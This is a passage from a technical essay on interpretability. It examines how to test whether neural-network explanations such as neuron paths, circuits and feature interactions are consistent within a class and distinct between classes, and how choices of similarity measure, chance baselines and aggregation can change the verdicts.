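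Merging paths limits the class tests, because a class path contains every connection that any of its images used and so doesn't show whether those images had similar paths. Qiu and colleagues measured what share of a new image's connections the path of its predicted class already contained. The share was almost always 1 for ordinary digits and mostly lower for adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network misclassify them. A large class path will contain most ordinary paths almost automatically, so the lower share for adversarial images is the more informative result. A simple detector of adversarial images based on such similarities scored between 0.82 and 0.95 against five common attacks on three networks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

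*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that effective-path similarity was not effective at detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. It also failed on fooling images, which people can't recognize but a network classifies confidently. When the predicted probability for an abnormal input is close to that for normal inputs, the extracted path can be the same as theirs. An input can therefore have a path that looks consistent with a class it doesn't belong to.

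Other measures also show a link between shared neurons and visual likeness. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) correlates neurons' contributions to different digits in a network with 50 hidden neurons, and finds the strongest correlations for look-alikes such as 4 and 9. In Qiu and colleagues' LeNet, the path for 4 is also closer to the path for 9 than to any other digit's, although the paths for 5 and 8 are even closer to each other.

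*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, within each class, its method selects some hidden units almost always and others almost never, and concludes that each class has its own common path. This pattern is good evidence of consistency within a class, but it doesn't show that the path is specific to that class. The same units could be selected most often in every class, as is nearly the case in the widest paths of Xie and colleagues.

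### One neuron per layer

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) limits each path to one neuron per layer. Its standard vision transformer has 12 layers with 3,072 candidate neurons each, so a path consists of 12 of the 36,864 candidates.

They choose the neurons for their joint influence. If $w^1, \dots, w^N$ are the activations of the chosen neurons in the first $N$ layers, and $F$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the joint attribution score is

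$$\text{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w^n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(t w^1, \dots, t w^N)}{\partial w^l} \, dt.$$

The variable $t$ scales all the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values, and the integral adds up how strongly the probability responds along the way. A greedy search tries every neuron in the first layer and keeps the one with the highest score, then finds the best neuron to combine with it in the second layer, and continues through the last layer.

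Wang and colleagues applied this method to four vision transformers, using 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the standard model, the paths had an average joint score of 0.408, compared with 0.041 for an earlier path method and −0.003 for taking the most active neuron in each layer. This lead is unsurprising because the method maximizes that score. Setting the path's neurons to zero reduced accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.3 points in three of the models and by 26.5 points in the fourth.

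To compare classes, they counted how often each neuron appeared in the paths of a class's 50 pictures. In most layers a few neurons appeared far more often than the others, so pictures of one class tend to share parts of their paths. They then put each class's frequencies in a table, with a row for each layer and a column for each neuron, and calculated the cosine between every two classes' tables. For classes picked at random, those with the most similar tables tended to be related in meaning, and those with the least similar tables tended to be unrelated.

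Wang and colleagues present these findings as plots and examples, not as average similarities within and between classes, so the findings do not show whether single-neuron paths separate classes better than the wider paths of Xie and colleagues. The table of frequencies also describes a class as a whole, so two classes could have similar tables even if hardly any two of their pictures had the same path, as long as the paths in both classes used the same neurons in similar proportions.

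### Circuits compared by class and by task

Since 2025, much of the work on paths has moved to circuits, and some researchers have begun to compare circuits in ways that closely resemble the class tests. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) extract one circuit for each class in vision transformers. They take 128 pictures that the model classifies correctly and use software to paint the object out of a copy of each. Then they replace the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from the painted-out copy, and discard the connection if the class score hardly changes.

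Related classes again had similar explanations. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared far more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which was closest to those for rifles. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class from different image samples, the Jaccard similarity was only 0.6 to 0.8. They attribute this to redundancy in the model, which may have several partly overlapping ways to recognize a class. But an unstable search for circuits could produce the same figures.

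Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, apply the tests to language models, with tasks in place of classes. They argue that a circuit should be consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. Each example's circuit contains the top 10% of units. They measured consistency as the share of a typical circuit made up of units that appear in at least half of the task's circuits.

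The answer depended almost entirely on the size of the units. The median share was 88.6% for large components, which number a few hundred to about 1,200 per model, and 3.9% for single neurons, which number hundreds of thousands. Neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's, compared with only 0.7 points for component circuits. Neither kind of circuit passed both tests. Preliminary results for one model suggest that sparse features, which are learned combinations of neurons meant to be easier to interpret, behave much like neurons.

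Large components have a similar effect to wide paths, because two tasks that rely on different neurons in the same component count as sharing it. Their circuits then overlap even if their computations don't. But Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that models actually reuse general-purpose mechanisms for many tasks. If so, the overlap is correct and the second premise, that different classes or tasks involve different computations, is wrong.

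They also ran a second method for finding circuits, and the results cast doubt on treating similarity between circuits as evidence that they are correct. For components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Either at least one of the methods produces stable circuits that miss much of what matters to the task, or the two methods measure different things.

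Circuits can differ considerably even within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds mean overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) groups inputs into frequency bands and finds more overlap within bands than between them in all five models. However, circuits from the same band share only 8 to 55 more connections than circuits from different bands do, out of 400 to 3,600 in each circuit. This difference is 0.51 to 1.56 times the standard deviation across repeated samples, so the paper advises caution about it. Xie and colleagues' table gives no measure of spread. Their gaps are mostly large, but the 2.9-point gap for AlexNet at $\alpha = 1$ could easily be small compared with the variation between pairs of inputs.

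### Interactions between input features

The interactions that Li and Zhang study are sets of input features, such as the word pair in the first section, not parts of the network. The general formula for the effect of a set $S$ in an input $x$ is

$$I(S \mid x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} \, v(x_T),$$

where $x_T$ is the input with only the features in $T$ left in place and $v$ is again the network's score. The alternating signs subtract whatever smaller groups of features already explain. Suppose a network scores pictures as cats and the two features are ears and whiskers:

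| Features left in place | Score | Effect of exactly this set |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Ears | 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Whiskers | 0.5 | 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 |
| Ears and whiskers | 4 | 4 − 0 − 0.5 + (−1) = 2.5 |

Together, the ears and whiskers add 2.5 more to the score than the sum of what each adds alone. In the networks that Li and Zhang examined, most interactions had effects close to zero. They call an interaction salient if its effect is more than 5% as strong as the strongest effect for that input, and they typically found 20 to 80 salient interactions. The list of salient interactions represents an explanation, as a neuron path does.

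To test whether interactions transfer across samples, Li and Zhang built a dictionary for one category of each data set. It holds the $k$ interactions that are most often salient in that category, here with a stricter threshold of 10%. If $\Omega_x$ is the set of salient interactions for input $x$ and $D_k$ is the dictionary, the coverage is

$$\rho(k) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}.$$

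Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones, in networks that included classifiers of tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes. This is a strong result for intra-class consistency, but it doesn't establish separability, because Li and Zhang didn't test whether a dictionary for motorbikes would cover the interactions in pictures of cars equally well. The wide paths show why that comparison matters.

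Discrimination power, their other measure, puts a number on the last of their four signs, the consistent direction of an effect. Let $m_S^+$ be the number of inputs in a category for which interaction $S$ is salient and raises the score, and $m_S^-$ the number for which it is salient and lowers it. Then

$$\beta(S) = \frac{\max(m_S^+, m_S^-)}{m_S^+ + m_S^-}.$$

If the interaction of ears and whiskers is salient in 40 cat pictures, raising the cat score in 36 and lowering it in 4, its discrimination power is 0.9. The lowest possible value is 0.5, because the larger group always contains at least half of the pictures. An interaction that is salient in only one picture automatically scores 1, so Li and Zhang weight each interaction by how often it is salient when they average the scores. The average was usually above 0.8. Neither the measure nor the sign it is based on compares classes.

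Interactions consist of input features, so they can also be compared between networks, even though a neuron in one network has no natural counterpart in another. Depending on the threshold, 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another network trained for the same task. The overlap was usually below 5% for random sets of the same size.

In the most useful experiment for judging the tests, Li and Zhang gave random labels to a growing share of the training examples in a data set about locating people indoors from wireless signals, and trained a new network for each share. As the share rose, the dictionaries covered fewer of the salient interactions and discrimination power fell. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effects.

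Unlike the sum of the effects, coverage and discrimination power depend on what a network has learned, which is good evidence that they measure more than the formula. An accurate explanation can therefore score low. A network that has memorized wrongly labelled examples one by one has little common logic for its classes, so an accurate explanation of its decisions would differ from one example to the next.

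## Choosing a distance between two explanations

When Li and Zhang trained networks on random labels, the scores fell because the networks had changed. A score can also change while the network and its explanations stay the same, if the explanations are compared in a different way. Deng and colleagues used cosine similarity and Xie and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, and the choice between these measures can change which explanations count as alike.

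### Five measures applied to one pair

Suppose that five channels make these contributions to the class scores of two pictures:

$$u = (8, 3, 2, 1, 0), \qquad v = (8, 1, 2, 3, 0)$$

Channel 1 contributes most in both pictures, and channels 2 and 4 have swapped values.

| Measure | Formula | Two explanations are the same if they have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | $\dfrac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$ | the same proportions | 0.95 |
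| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k - v_k)^2}$ | the same value in every entry | 2.83 |
| Spearman rank correlation | $1 - \dfrac{6 \sum_k D_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$ | the same order of entries | 0.60 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top two | $\dfrac{\lvert A \cap B \rvert}{\lvert A \cup B \rvert}$ | the same members | 0.33 |
| Wasserstein distance | $\sum_k \lvert U_k - V_k \rvert$ | the same share of the total in every place | 0.29 |

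Here $D_k$ is the difference between channel $k$'s ranks in the two pictures, $A$ and $B$ are the sets of the two largest contributors, and $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the shares of the total held by the first $k$ entries. For identical explanations, the two distances are 0 and the other three measures are 1.

The cosine is high because channel 1 dominates both vectors, and the Jaccard overlap is low because the vectors share only one of their top two channels. Doubling every entry of $v$ would raise the Euclidean distance to 9.70 and leave the other four results unchanged.

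The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Here 2/14 of the total moves two places, so the distance is 0.29. Counting places makes sense if the five numbers are neighbouring cells of a heatmap, but channels are numbered arbitrarily. If channels 2 and 4 were numbered next to each other, the distance would be 0.14. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits heatmaps and other distributions over positions, but not channel contributions.

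### Signed contributions, sets and graphs

Contributions can be negative, and a good measure keeps their sign, as the cosine and the Euclidean distance do. Rank correlations often lose the sign because many researchers rank features by absolute value, as in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A contribution of −3 then has the same rank as a contribution of 3, although the first is evidence against the class and the second is evidence for it. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) avoids this by first counting how many features have opposite signs in the two explanations. It excludes methods with more than 15% disagreement and then correlates the values.

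Rank correlations also give small contributions a lot of influence. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that swapping the two most important features lowers Spearman's and Kendall's correlations as much as swapping the two least important. In a decision pattern with 512 channels, most of them near zero, the order of the near-zero channels is probably mostly noise, but those channels make up most of the ranking. Rank-biased overlap reduces this problem by comparing the two rankings' top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the early comparisons.

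Jaccard similarity is the natural choice for comparing sets of neurons because it ignores neurons that neither set contains. Xie and colleagues, however, grouped paths into clusters by writing each path as a list of ones and zeros and running k-means, which normally uses squared Euclidean distance. For such lists, that distance is the number of neurons that belong to exactly one of the two paths. Two paths of 10 neurons with nothing in common are 20 apart, while two paths of 100 neurons that share 85 are 30 apart. The Jaccard similarities are 0 and 0.74, so the two measures rank these pairs in opposite order.

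When explanations are graphs, their connections need to be compared as well as their neurons. If P feeds channel 1 and Q feeds channel 2 in one explanation, but P feeds channel 2 and Q feeds channel 1 in the other, the Jaccard similarity is 1 for neurons and 0 for connections. When the connections have non-negative strengths, one can take the smaller and the larger of the two strengths for each connection, then divide the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. For the strengths in $u$ and $v$, this gives 12/16, or 0.75.

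### The cosine of unrelated vectors

A similarity of 0.6 is impressive only if unrelated explanations would usually score much lower. For two long vectors with independent entries of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the products $u_k v_k$ average $\mu^2$ and the squares average $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. The expected cosine is therefore approximately

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If the entries of two independent random vectors average zero, the cosine between the vectors is close to 0, typically within about 0.04 when each has 512 entries. If the entries are half-normal, meaning the absolute values of normally distributed numbers with mean zero, the cosine is close to $2/\pi$, or 0.64. Two unrelated vectors can therefore have a cosine of 0.64 merely because neither contains a negative number.

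*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* rejects the cosine in high dimensions because random vectors are nearly at right angles. This helps the class tests, because a cosine of 0.3 between two long signed vectors is unlikely to be due to chance. The cosine is harder to interpret for vectors with no negative entries, because even random ones have a cosine well above zero.

Deng and colleagues compare activation patterns with decision patterns. Activation patterns in these networks contain no negative numbers, because the last convolutional layer replaces negative values with zero, but decision patterns can, because a channel can have a negative weight for a class. The cosine similarity expected by chance is therefore higher for activation patterns, which makes them look more consistent and less separable than they would if both kinds of pattern had the same chance level. As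 a result, the raw cosines probably overstate the decision patterns' lead on confusability and understate their lead on consistency.

It is hard to say by how much. The figure of 0.64 applies to half-normal entries, and sparser vectors have a lower chance level. If half the entries are zero and the rest half-normal, the chance level drops to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Decision patterns don't average zero either, since their entries have to add up to a high score for the class.

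### Subtracting the overall mean

One way to make the two representations more comparable is to subtract the average vector over all inputs of all classes from every vector before taking the cosine. For example, (1, 3) and (3, 1) have a cosine of 0.6. Their mean is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is −1. The raw cosine doesn't show that the two vectors differ from the average in opposite directions.

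For the two cats and two dogs of the earlier sections, centring changes the consistencies as follows:

| Representation | Cats, raw | Cats, centred | Dogs, raw | Dogs, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Decision pattern | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Centring increases the decision patterns' lead on consistency, most of all for the dogs. Dog B activates channel 1 more than the average picture does and Dog A activates it much less, so relative to the average their activation patterns have almost nothing in common. In a real network, centring could have a smaller effect or favour activation patterns. Deng and colleagues' scores are cosines computed without centring.

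Centring has drawbacks too. It removes channel 2 from the example, because that channel contributes 1 to every picture's score. This is reasonable when the aim is to tell classes apart, but channel 2 does supply part of each score, and consistency measured after centring no longer reflects this. The result also depends on which inputs go into the mean. If 90% of the pictures are dogs, the mean lies close to the dogs' explanations, and what remains of each one after the subtraction may be mostly noise. Averaging within each class first and then averaging the class means prevents this.

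Centring also changes the chance level. Once the overall mean is zero, the averages of $C$ equally large classes sum to zero, so if these averages have equal lengths, the cosine between two of them is $-1/(C-1)$ on average. This is −0.11 for ten classes but −1 for two, so centring makes excellent separation almost automatic when there are only two classes.

The Pearson correlation also subtracts a mean, but it uses the mean of each vector's own entries. It would remove the cosine similarity of 0.64 between the half-normal vectors, but not the similarity that arises when the same few channels are strong in every picture.

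### The overlap of random sets

The Jaccard similarity has a chance level that rises with the size of the sets. Suppose two sets each contain a share $w$ of a layer's $n$ neurons, picked at random. They have about $w^2 n$ neurons in common, and their union contains $2wn - w^2 n$. The expected overlap is therefore close to

$$J_0 = \frac{w^2}{2w - w^2} = \frac{w}{2-w}.$$

At $w = 0.988$, the width of Xie and colleagues' widest ImageNet paths, the overlap between random sets would be 0.976, nearly as high as that between paths of different classes.

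A simple correction rescales the similarity so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical sets:

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{J - J_0}{1 - J_0}$$

Applied to some of the similarities that Xie and colleagues report, it gives:

| Network and data | Share $w$ | Chance level | Within classes, raw | Within classes, corrected | Between classes, raw | Between classes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
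| Five-layer network, MNIST, α = 0.7 | 0.093 | 0.05 | 0.577 | 0.56 | 0.347 | 0.31 |
| AlexNet, SVHN, α = 0.7 | 0.230 | 0.13 | 0.478 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.20 |
| AlexNet, SVHN, α = 1 | 0.646 | 0.48 | 0.783 | 0.59 | 0.754 | 0.53 |
| VGG16, ImageNet, α = 0.7 | 0.411 | 0.26 | 0.549 | 0.39 | 0.322 | 0.09 |
| VGG16, ImageNet, α = 1 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.979 | 0.11 |

At $\alpha = 0.7$, the raw similarity between classes is about the same for MNIST and ImageNet. After correction, it is 0.31 for MNIST and 0.09 for ImageNet. The ImageNet paths are so much wider that chance could produce most of their overlap, whereas the MNIST digits share far more neurons than they would by chance.

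The last row is the most surprising because the raw gap is only two points, yet after correction paths of the same class are nearly identical and the similarity between paths of different classes is close to chance. Apparently the few neurons that a path leaves out are largely the same for pictures of one class and different for other classes. These omissions may be enough to separate the classes, but a path that includes nearly all the neurons is still a poor explanation of any decision.

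These corrected values are rough. When $J_0$ is 0.976, a change of 0.1 points in the raw similarity moves the corrected one by about 0.04, so rounding the raw similarity can noticeably change the result. The formula also assumes that every layer has the same share of neurons in the path, and unequal shares raise the overlap expected by chance. If nine of ten layers contained all their neurons and the tenth contained 88%, the average share would still be 98.8%, but random sets would overlap by 97.9%, the same figure reported between classes.

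Lists of the top $k$ features behave in the same way. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports an average Jaccard similarity of 0.84 between two methods' top ten features, and warns that a $k$ close to the total number of features inflates the score. Two random choices of 10 features have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05 when there are 100 features to choose from, but about 0.71 when there are only 12.

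Random sets are also a lenient baseline for the class tests. They are equally likely to include any neuron, whereas some neurons are probably important for every input. An overlap above chance may therefore come from these common neurons rather than the class. Pairs of inputs from different classes are a stricter baseline because their paths also share the common neurons.

### Strength, scale and dominant channels

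The cosine ignores length, so it treats a confident decision and an uncertain one as identical if their contributions have the same proportions. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) defends this, arguing that comparisons should reflect differences in an explanation's logic, not its overall scale. That is reasonable for comparing decision logic, but an average cosine won't show that half the pictures in a class were classified by a narrow margin. The length of each vector, or simply the class score, provides that information.

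A more serious problem is that cosines depend on the scale of individual entries, which can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models that recommend items to users. Such a model learns a vector for every user and every item, and predicts a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying one entry by ten in all the user vectors and dividing it by ten in all the item vectors leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines between items. Under one common training method, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. In an extreme case, one of them makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

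The same thing can happen between the last channels of an image network and its output weights. If channel 2 becomes ten times as active and its weight for every class becomes ten times smaller, all the scores stay the same. The activation patterns of Cat A and Dog A change from (2, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 2) to (2, 10, 0.5) and (0, 10, 2), and their cosine rises from 0.39 to 0.97. Each contribution in a decision pattern is an activation times a weight, so the decision patterns don't change and their cosine stays at 0.06.

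Contributions share a unit, points of the class score, so one channel's contribution can be meaningfully compared with another's. Activations have no common unit. This difference is a better argument for decision patterns than their scores on the tests. In practice, training often settles the scale of activations. Steck and colleagues show that penalizing large values in the user and item vectors separately during training leaves no freedom to rescale them, but whether the resulting cosines are the most meaningful ones is still an open question. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may be penalized differently. One of their remedies is to standardize the data before training.

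A few large entries can also dominate the cosine. Suppose channel 1 contributes 20 points in each of two pictures, and the other 511 channels make unrelated contributions that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected cosine is about $400/(400 + 511 \times 0.25)$, or 0.76, although the two pictures agree only on channel 1.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured how much the choice of similarity measure matters for vectors that represent sentences. The study scored sentence pairs with 19 measures on vectors from 19 language models and compared the scores with known labels, such as ratings of how similar the sentences are. In ten models, the variation was spread over many dimensions, and the best alternative to the cosine improved the correlation with the labels by only 0.001. In the other nine, a few dimensions dominated,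 and the improvement averaged 0.055. Rank-based measures and measures that add up absolute differences did best in these nine models. Removing the dominant directions restored most of the cosine's accuracy there, which suggests that those directions had reduced it.

Parupudi's result doesn't show that ranks are better for decision patterns, because Parupudi had labels for which sentences were similar, and explanations have no such labels. A channel that supplies 20 points of a score is also a large part of the decision, so it should have a large weight in the cosine. This becomes a problem if the same channel dominates in every class, because all explanations then look alike. Recomputing the cosine without the largest channels shows how far the result depends on them.

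### Heatmaps of an object that moves

Moving Cat A to the opposite corner leaves its decision pattern unchanged but reverses its heatmap, from (2.25, 1.75, 0.75, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.75, 1.75, 2.25). The two heatmaps have a cosine similarity of 0.43 and a rank correlation of −1, the lowest possible.

Deng and colleagues show a real pair of this kind, two dog pictures with very similar decision patterns but clearly different heatmaps. They conclude that heatmaps don't reliably show whether the model reasons in the same way. This conclusion holds for heatmaps compared position by position even when both are perfectly accurate, because the measure counts a change in position as a change in explanation.

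The Wasserstein distance reduces this effect. If all of a heatmap's weight is in one cell and moves by one cell or by ten, the cosine between the original and the shifted heatmap is 0 in both cases, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 or 10. *AttributionScanner* (2024), a tool for finding groups of images on which a model fails, uses the Wasserstein distance for heatmaps and the cosine for feature vectors. But two heatmaps that highlight a cat on opposite sides of the picture are still far apart by this measure. Making the comparison independent of position requires adding up each heatmap's contributions over positions, as the decision pattern does, or cropping the heatmaps to the object first.

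Summing an explanation over positions loses nothing that the last step of ResNet or GoogLeNet uses, but the standard VGG16 passes the individual positions on to its later layers. If VGG16 relies on the sky being at the top of the picture, a summed explanation will miss this.

The Wasserstein distance also requires values that are non-negative and add up to 1. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that converting a heatmap to this form restricts the comparison to evidence that supports the class. For example, (4, 1, −3) and (4, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.81, but they become identical when negative values are replaced with zeros.

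*How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) tested several heatmap distances directly. In one test, a spot moved from one corner of a small image towards another in 100 steps. In the other, the heatmap received more and more noise. All the distances rose as they should, but they had different practical faults:

- The Wasserstein distance was expensive to compute.
- The Dice score, an overlap measure similar to Jaccard's, was unstable when the highlighted area was small.
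- The Euclidean distance and structural similarity, a measure that comes from judging image quality, varied more from one noisy copy to the next.

The paper uses the absolute value of the rank correlation. This seems safe for comparing explanations of the same image from different models, which was the paper's purpose. It would be a bad choice for comparing different images of one class, because Cat A's correlation of −1 would count as a perfect match.

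### One set of explanations, opposite verdicts

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, applied several measures to the same explanations. SHAP estimates a feature's importance by replacing the values of some features with values from a sample of other cases. They ran SHAP five times per input, with a sample of 100 cases each time, and compared the runs in pairs. They used a random model to set a threshold for each measure. For the Euclidean distance, the model divided a fixed total among the features at random, and for the rankings it randomly disturbed a common order.

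The explanations looked stable when distance was Euclidean, and the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every model and data set. When distance was based on the overlap of the top three features, 10% to 65% of pairs exceeded the threshold on a large credit data set, depending on the model and the sampling method. Even the most important feature differed in 43% of the pairs for one neural network.

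Cosine similarity and rank correlation can disagree about the same two explanations. The contributions (0.31, 0.30, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.30, 0.31) have a cosine above 0.99 but a rank correlation of −1, because a tiny change can reorder features that contribute almost equally. The appropriate measure depends on how the explanation will be used. A rejected loan applicant who receives the top three reasons will notice when they change, so rank correlation suits that use. If the question is whether the model reached two decisions by the same computation, a difference of 0.02 hardly matters, and the cosine or the Euclidean distance is more appropriate.

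The 0% is less reassuring than it looks because the random model for the Euclidean distance always divides a total of 0.4, however large the actual contributions are. If the contributions to a prediction add up to much less than that, the distances between explanations will stay below the threshold even if the explanations are unrelated. The cosine avoids this problem because it does not depend on the total.

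### Choosing before the results are in

A researcher who looks at the scores first can nearly always find a combination of the five measures, centring and $k$ that favours the preferred explanation. Fixing the distance before computing any scores avoids this. The choice should depend on what the explanation contains and on which differences would mean a different decision logic. The cosine usually suits signed contributions, with the strength reported separately. The Jaccard similarity suits neuron sets, computed in each layer, and graphs, computed on connections. For heatmaps, the researcher must decide whether position matters. The researcher should also decide in advance how to treat negative values, which $k$ to use, whether to centre, and how to measure the chance level, either on random sets or on pairs from different classes.

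A second measure should accompany the first, and it should be one that can give a different result. On vectors scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), so reporting both adds nothing. Parupudi found that the cosine, the angle and the Pearson correlation ranked sentence pairs in almost the same order. The cosine and the overlap of the top ten channels make a more useful pair, because a few dominant channels can keep the cosine high while most of the top ten change. If the two measures give conflicting results, the paper should report both, along with the entries responsible for the difference.

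## From pairwise distances to a class score

A hundred pictures from each of 100 classes give 10,000 explanations and about 50 million pairs. Even with a well-chosen distance, a researcher has to combine the pairwise distances into one number per class, or one for the whole collection. How they are combined can change which explanations score best.

### Five scores for six explanations

Suppose each explanation is a vector of two channels' contributions, scaled to length 1. Each explanation then has an angle between 0° (only channel 1 contributes) and 90° (only channel 2 contributes), and the cosine similarity of two explanations is the cosine of the difference between their angles. The explanations for two cats are at 0° and 10°, those for two foxes at 20° and 60°, and those for two dogs at 80° and 90°.

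| Score | Cats | Foxes | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine within the class | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Mean cosine with pictures of the other classes | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Cosine between the class average and the closest other average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Ratio of between-class to within-class distance | 10.7 | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Silhouette score | 0.93 | −0.71 | 0.95 |

The mean cosines are averages over pairs of pictures. Deng and colleagues use the cosine between class averages as their measure of confusability. The ratio is the mean distance from a class's average to the other class averages, divided by the mean distance from that class's average to its own members.

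The silhouette score comes from research on clustering. As Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, define it, each point has a mean distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and a mean distance $b$ to the closest other cluster, and its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when a point is closer to another cluster than to its own. In the table, the clusters are the classes, the distance is 1 minus the cosine, and each class's score is the mean of its pictures' scores.

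Only the silhouette score clearly shows that the foxes overlap with other classes. The fox at 20° is closer to both cats than to the other fox, and the fox at 60° is closer to both dogs. The foxes still seem to pass on mean cosine, which is higher within the class than with other classes, and on the ratio, which is well above 1. The mean over all other classes obscures the overlap because it combines each fox's close neighbours with a class that is far away. Averages over the whole collection, 0.91 within classes and 0.53 between them, make the overlap even harder to see.

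### Why class averages look more alike than their members

Scores based on pairs and scores based on class averages are not on the same scale. Take two classes $c$ and $d$ of $n$ unit vectors each. Let $w_c$ and $w_d$ be the mean cosines within the classes, $b$ the mean cosine between them, and $m_c$ and $m_d$ the class averages. The dot product of the two averages is exactly $b$, because it is the mean of all the cross-class dot products. The squared length of $m_c$ is the mean of all $n^2$ dot products within the class. In $n$ of these a vector meets itself, which gives 1, so

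$$\lVert m_c \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big) w_c \approx w_c$$

for a large class. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

$$\cos(m_c, m_d) \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{w_c \, w_d}}.$$

If the mean cosine is 0.5 within both classes and 0.3 between them, the cosine between the two class averages is 0.6. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual pictures and leaves what the class has in common, so the averages are more alike than their members. A reader who compared 0.6 with 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the pictures resemble the other class more than their own.

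Deng and colleagues measure consistency over pairs and confusability between class averages. They summarize their results as similarities above 0.9 within classes and below 0.5 across them. The mismatch between pairs and averages hardly matters for classes this compact, since a confusability of 0.5 corresponds to a mean cross-class similarity of at least 0.45.

It matters more for VGG16 on TinyImageNet, where activation patterns had slightly lower confusability but decision patterns were much more consistent. If every class had the average consistency, the formula would give these values:

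| VGG16, TinyImageNet | Activation patterns | Decision patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine within classes | 0.586 | 0.845 |
| Cosine between closest class averages | 0.463 | 0.492 |
| Implied mean cosine with the closest class | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Implied silhouette score | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Activation patterns separate the classes by a wide margin when measured over pairs, but decision patterns are clearly better by the silhouette score. Activation patterns from different classes are far apart mainly because all activation patterns are far apart, even within a class. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that the apparent tie on separability comes from the choice of score.

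The expected cosine between class averages also depends on class size. With the same means of 0.5 and 0.3, it is about 0.4 for classes of two pictures, 0.55 for ten and 0.6 for very many. Adding pictures therefore makes classes look less separable even when the explanations are no different. Computing $b / \sqrt{w_c w_d}$ directly from pairs of different pictures removes this effect.

### The closest class among many

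Confusability takes the maximum over all other classes, so adding a class can raise an existing class's score but never lower it, as long as the explanations stay the same. If the cosines between class averages varied like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, the expected confusability would be 0.35 with 10 classes, 0.45 with 100 and 0.52 with 1,000.

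This may explain part of the rise in confusability that Deng and colleagues found for ResNet between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but probably not all of it. Confusability falls from 0.548 on CIFAR-100 to 0.323 on TinyImageNet, which has twice as many classes. How similar particular classes are and how good the network is evidently matter too. To separate these influences, one can draw many random subsets of ten classes from each dataset and compute confusability within each subset.

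The silhouette score has the same weakness because $b$ is a minimum over the other classes. The mean over all other classes doesn't rise systematically, but it can hide a single pair of classes with nearly identical explanations. Reporting every class's score avoids having to choose between these faults. Deng and colleagues do this in box plots with one point per class.

### Large classes and small ones

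If 90% of the pictures in the example were cats and the scores of the three classes stayed the same, the mean silhouette score over all pictures would rise from 0.39 to 0.85, even though the foxes would be as badly separated as before.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed this effect with four artificial clusters of 100 points each, two of which overlapped. The mean score was 0.623. They then added 5,000 points to a cluster far from the others, which raised the mean over points by 41% but hardly changed the mean over clusters. When they instead enlarged a cluster close to others, the mean over points fell. They also warn that drawing a random sample from the whole collection to save computation can lose small clusters entirely, and recommend drawing the same number of points from each cluster.

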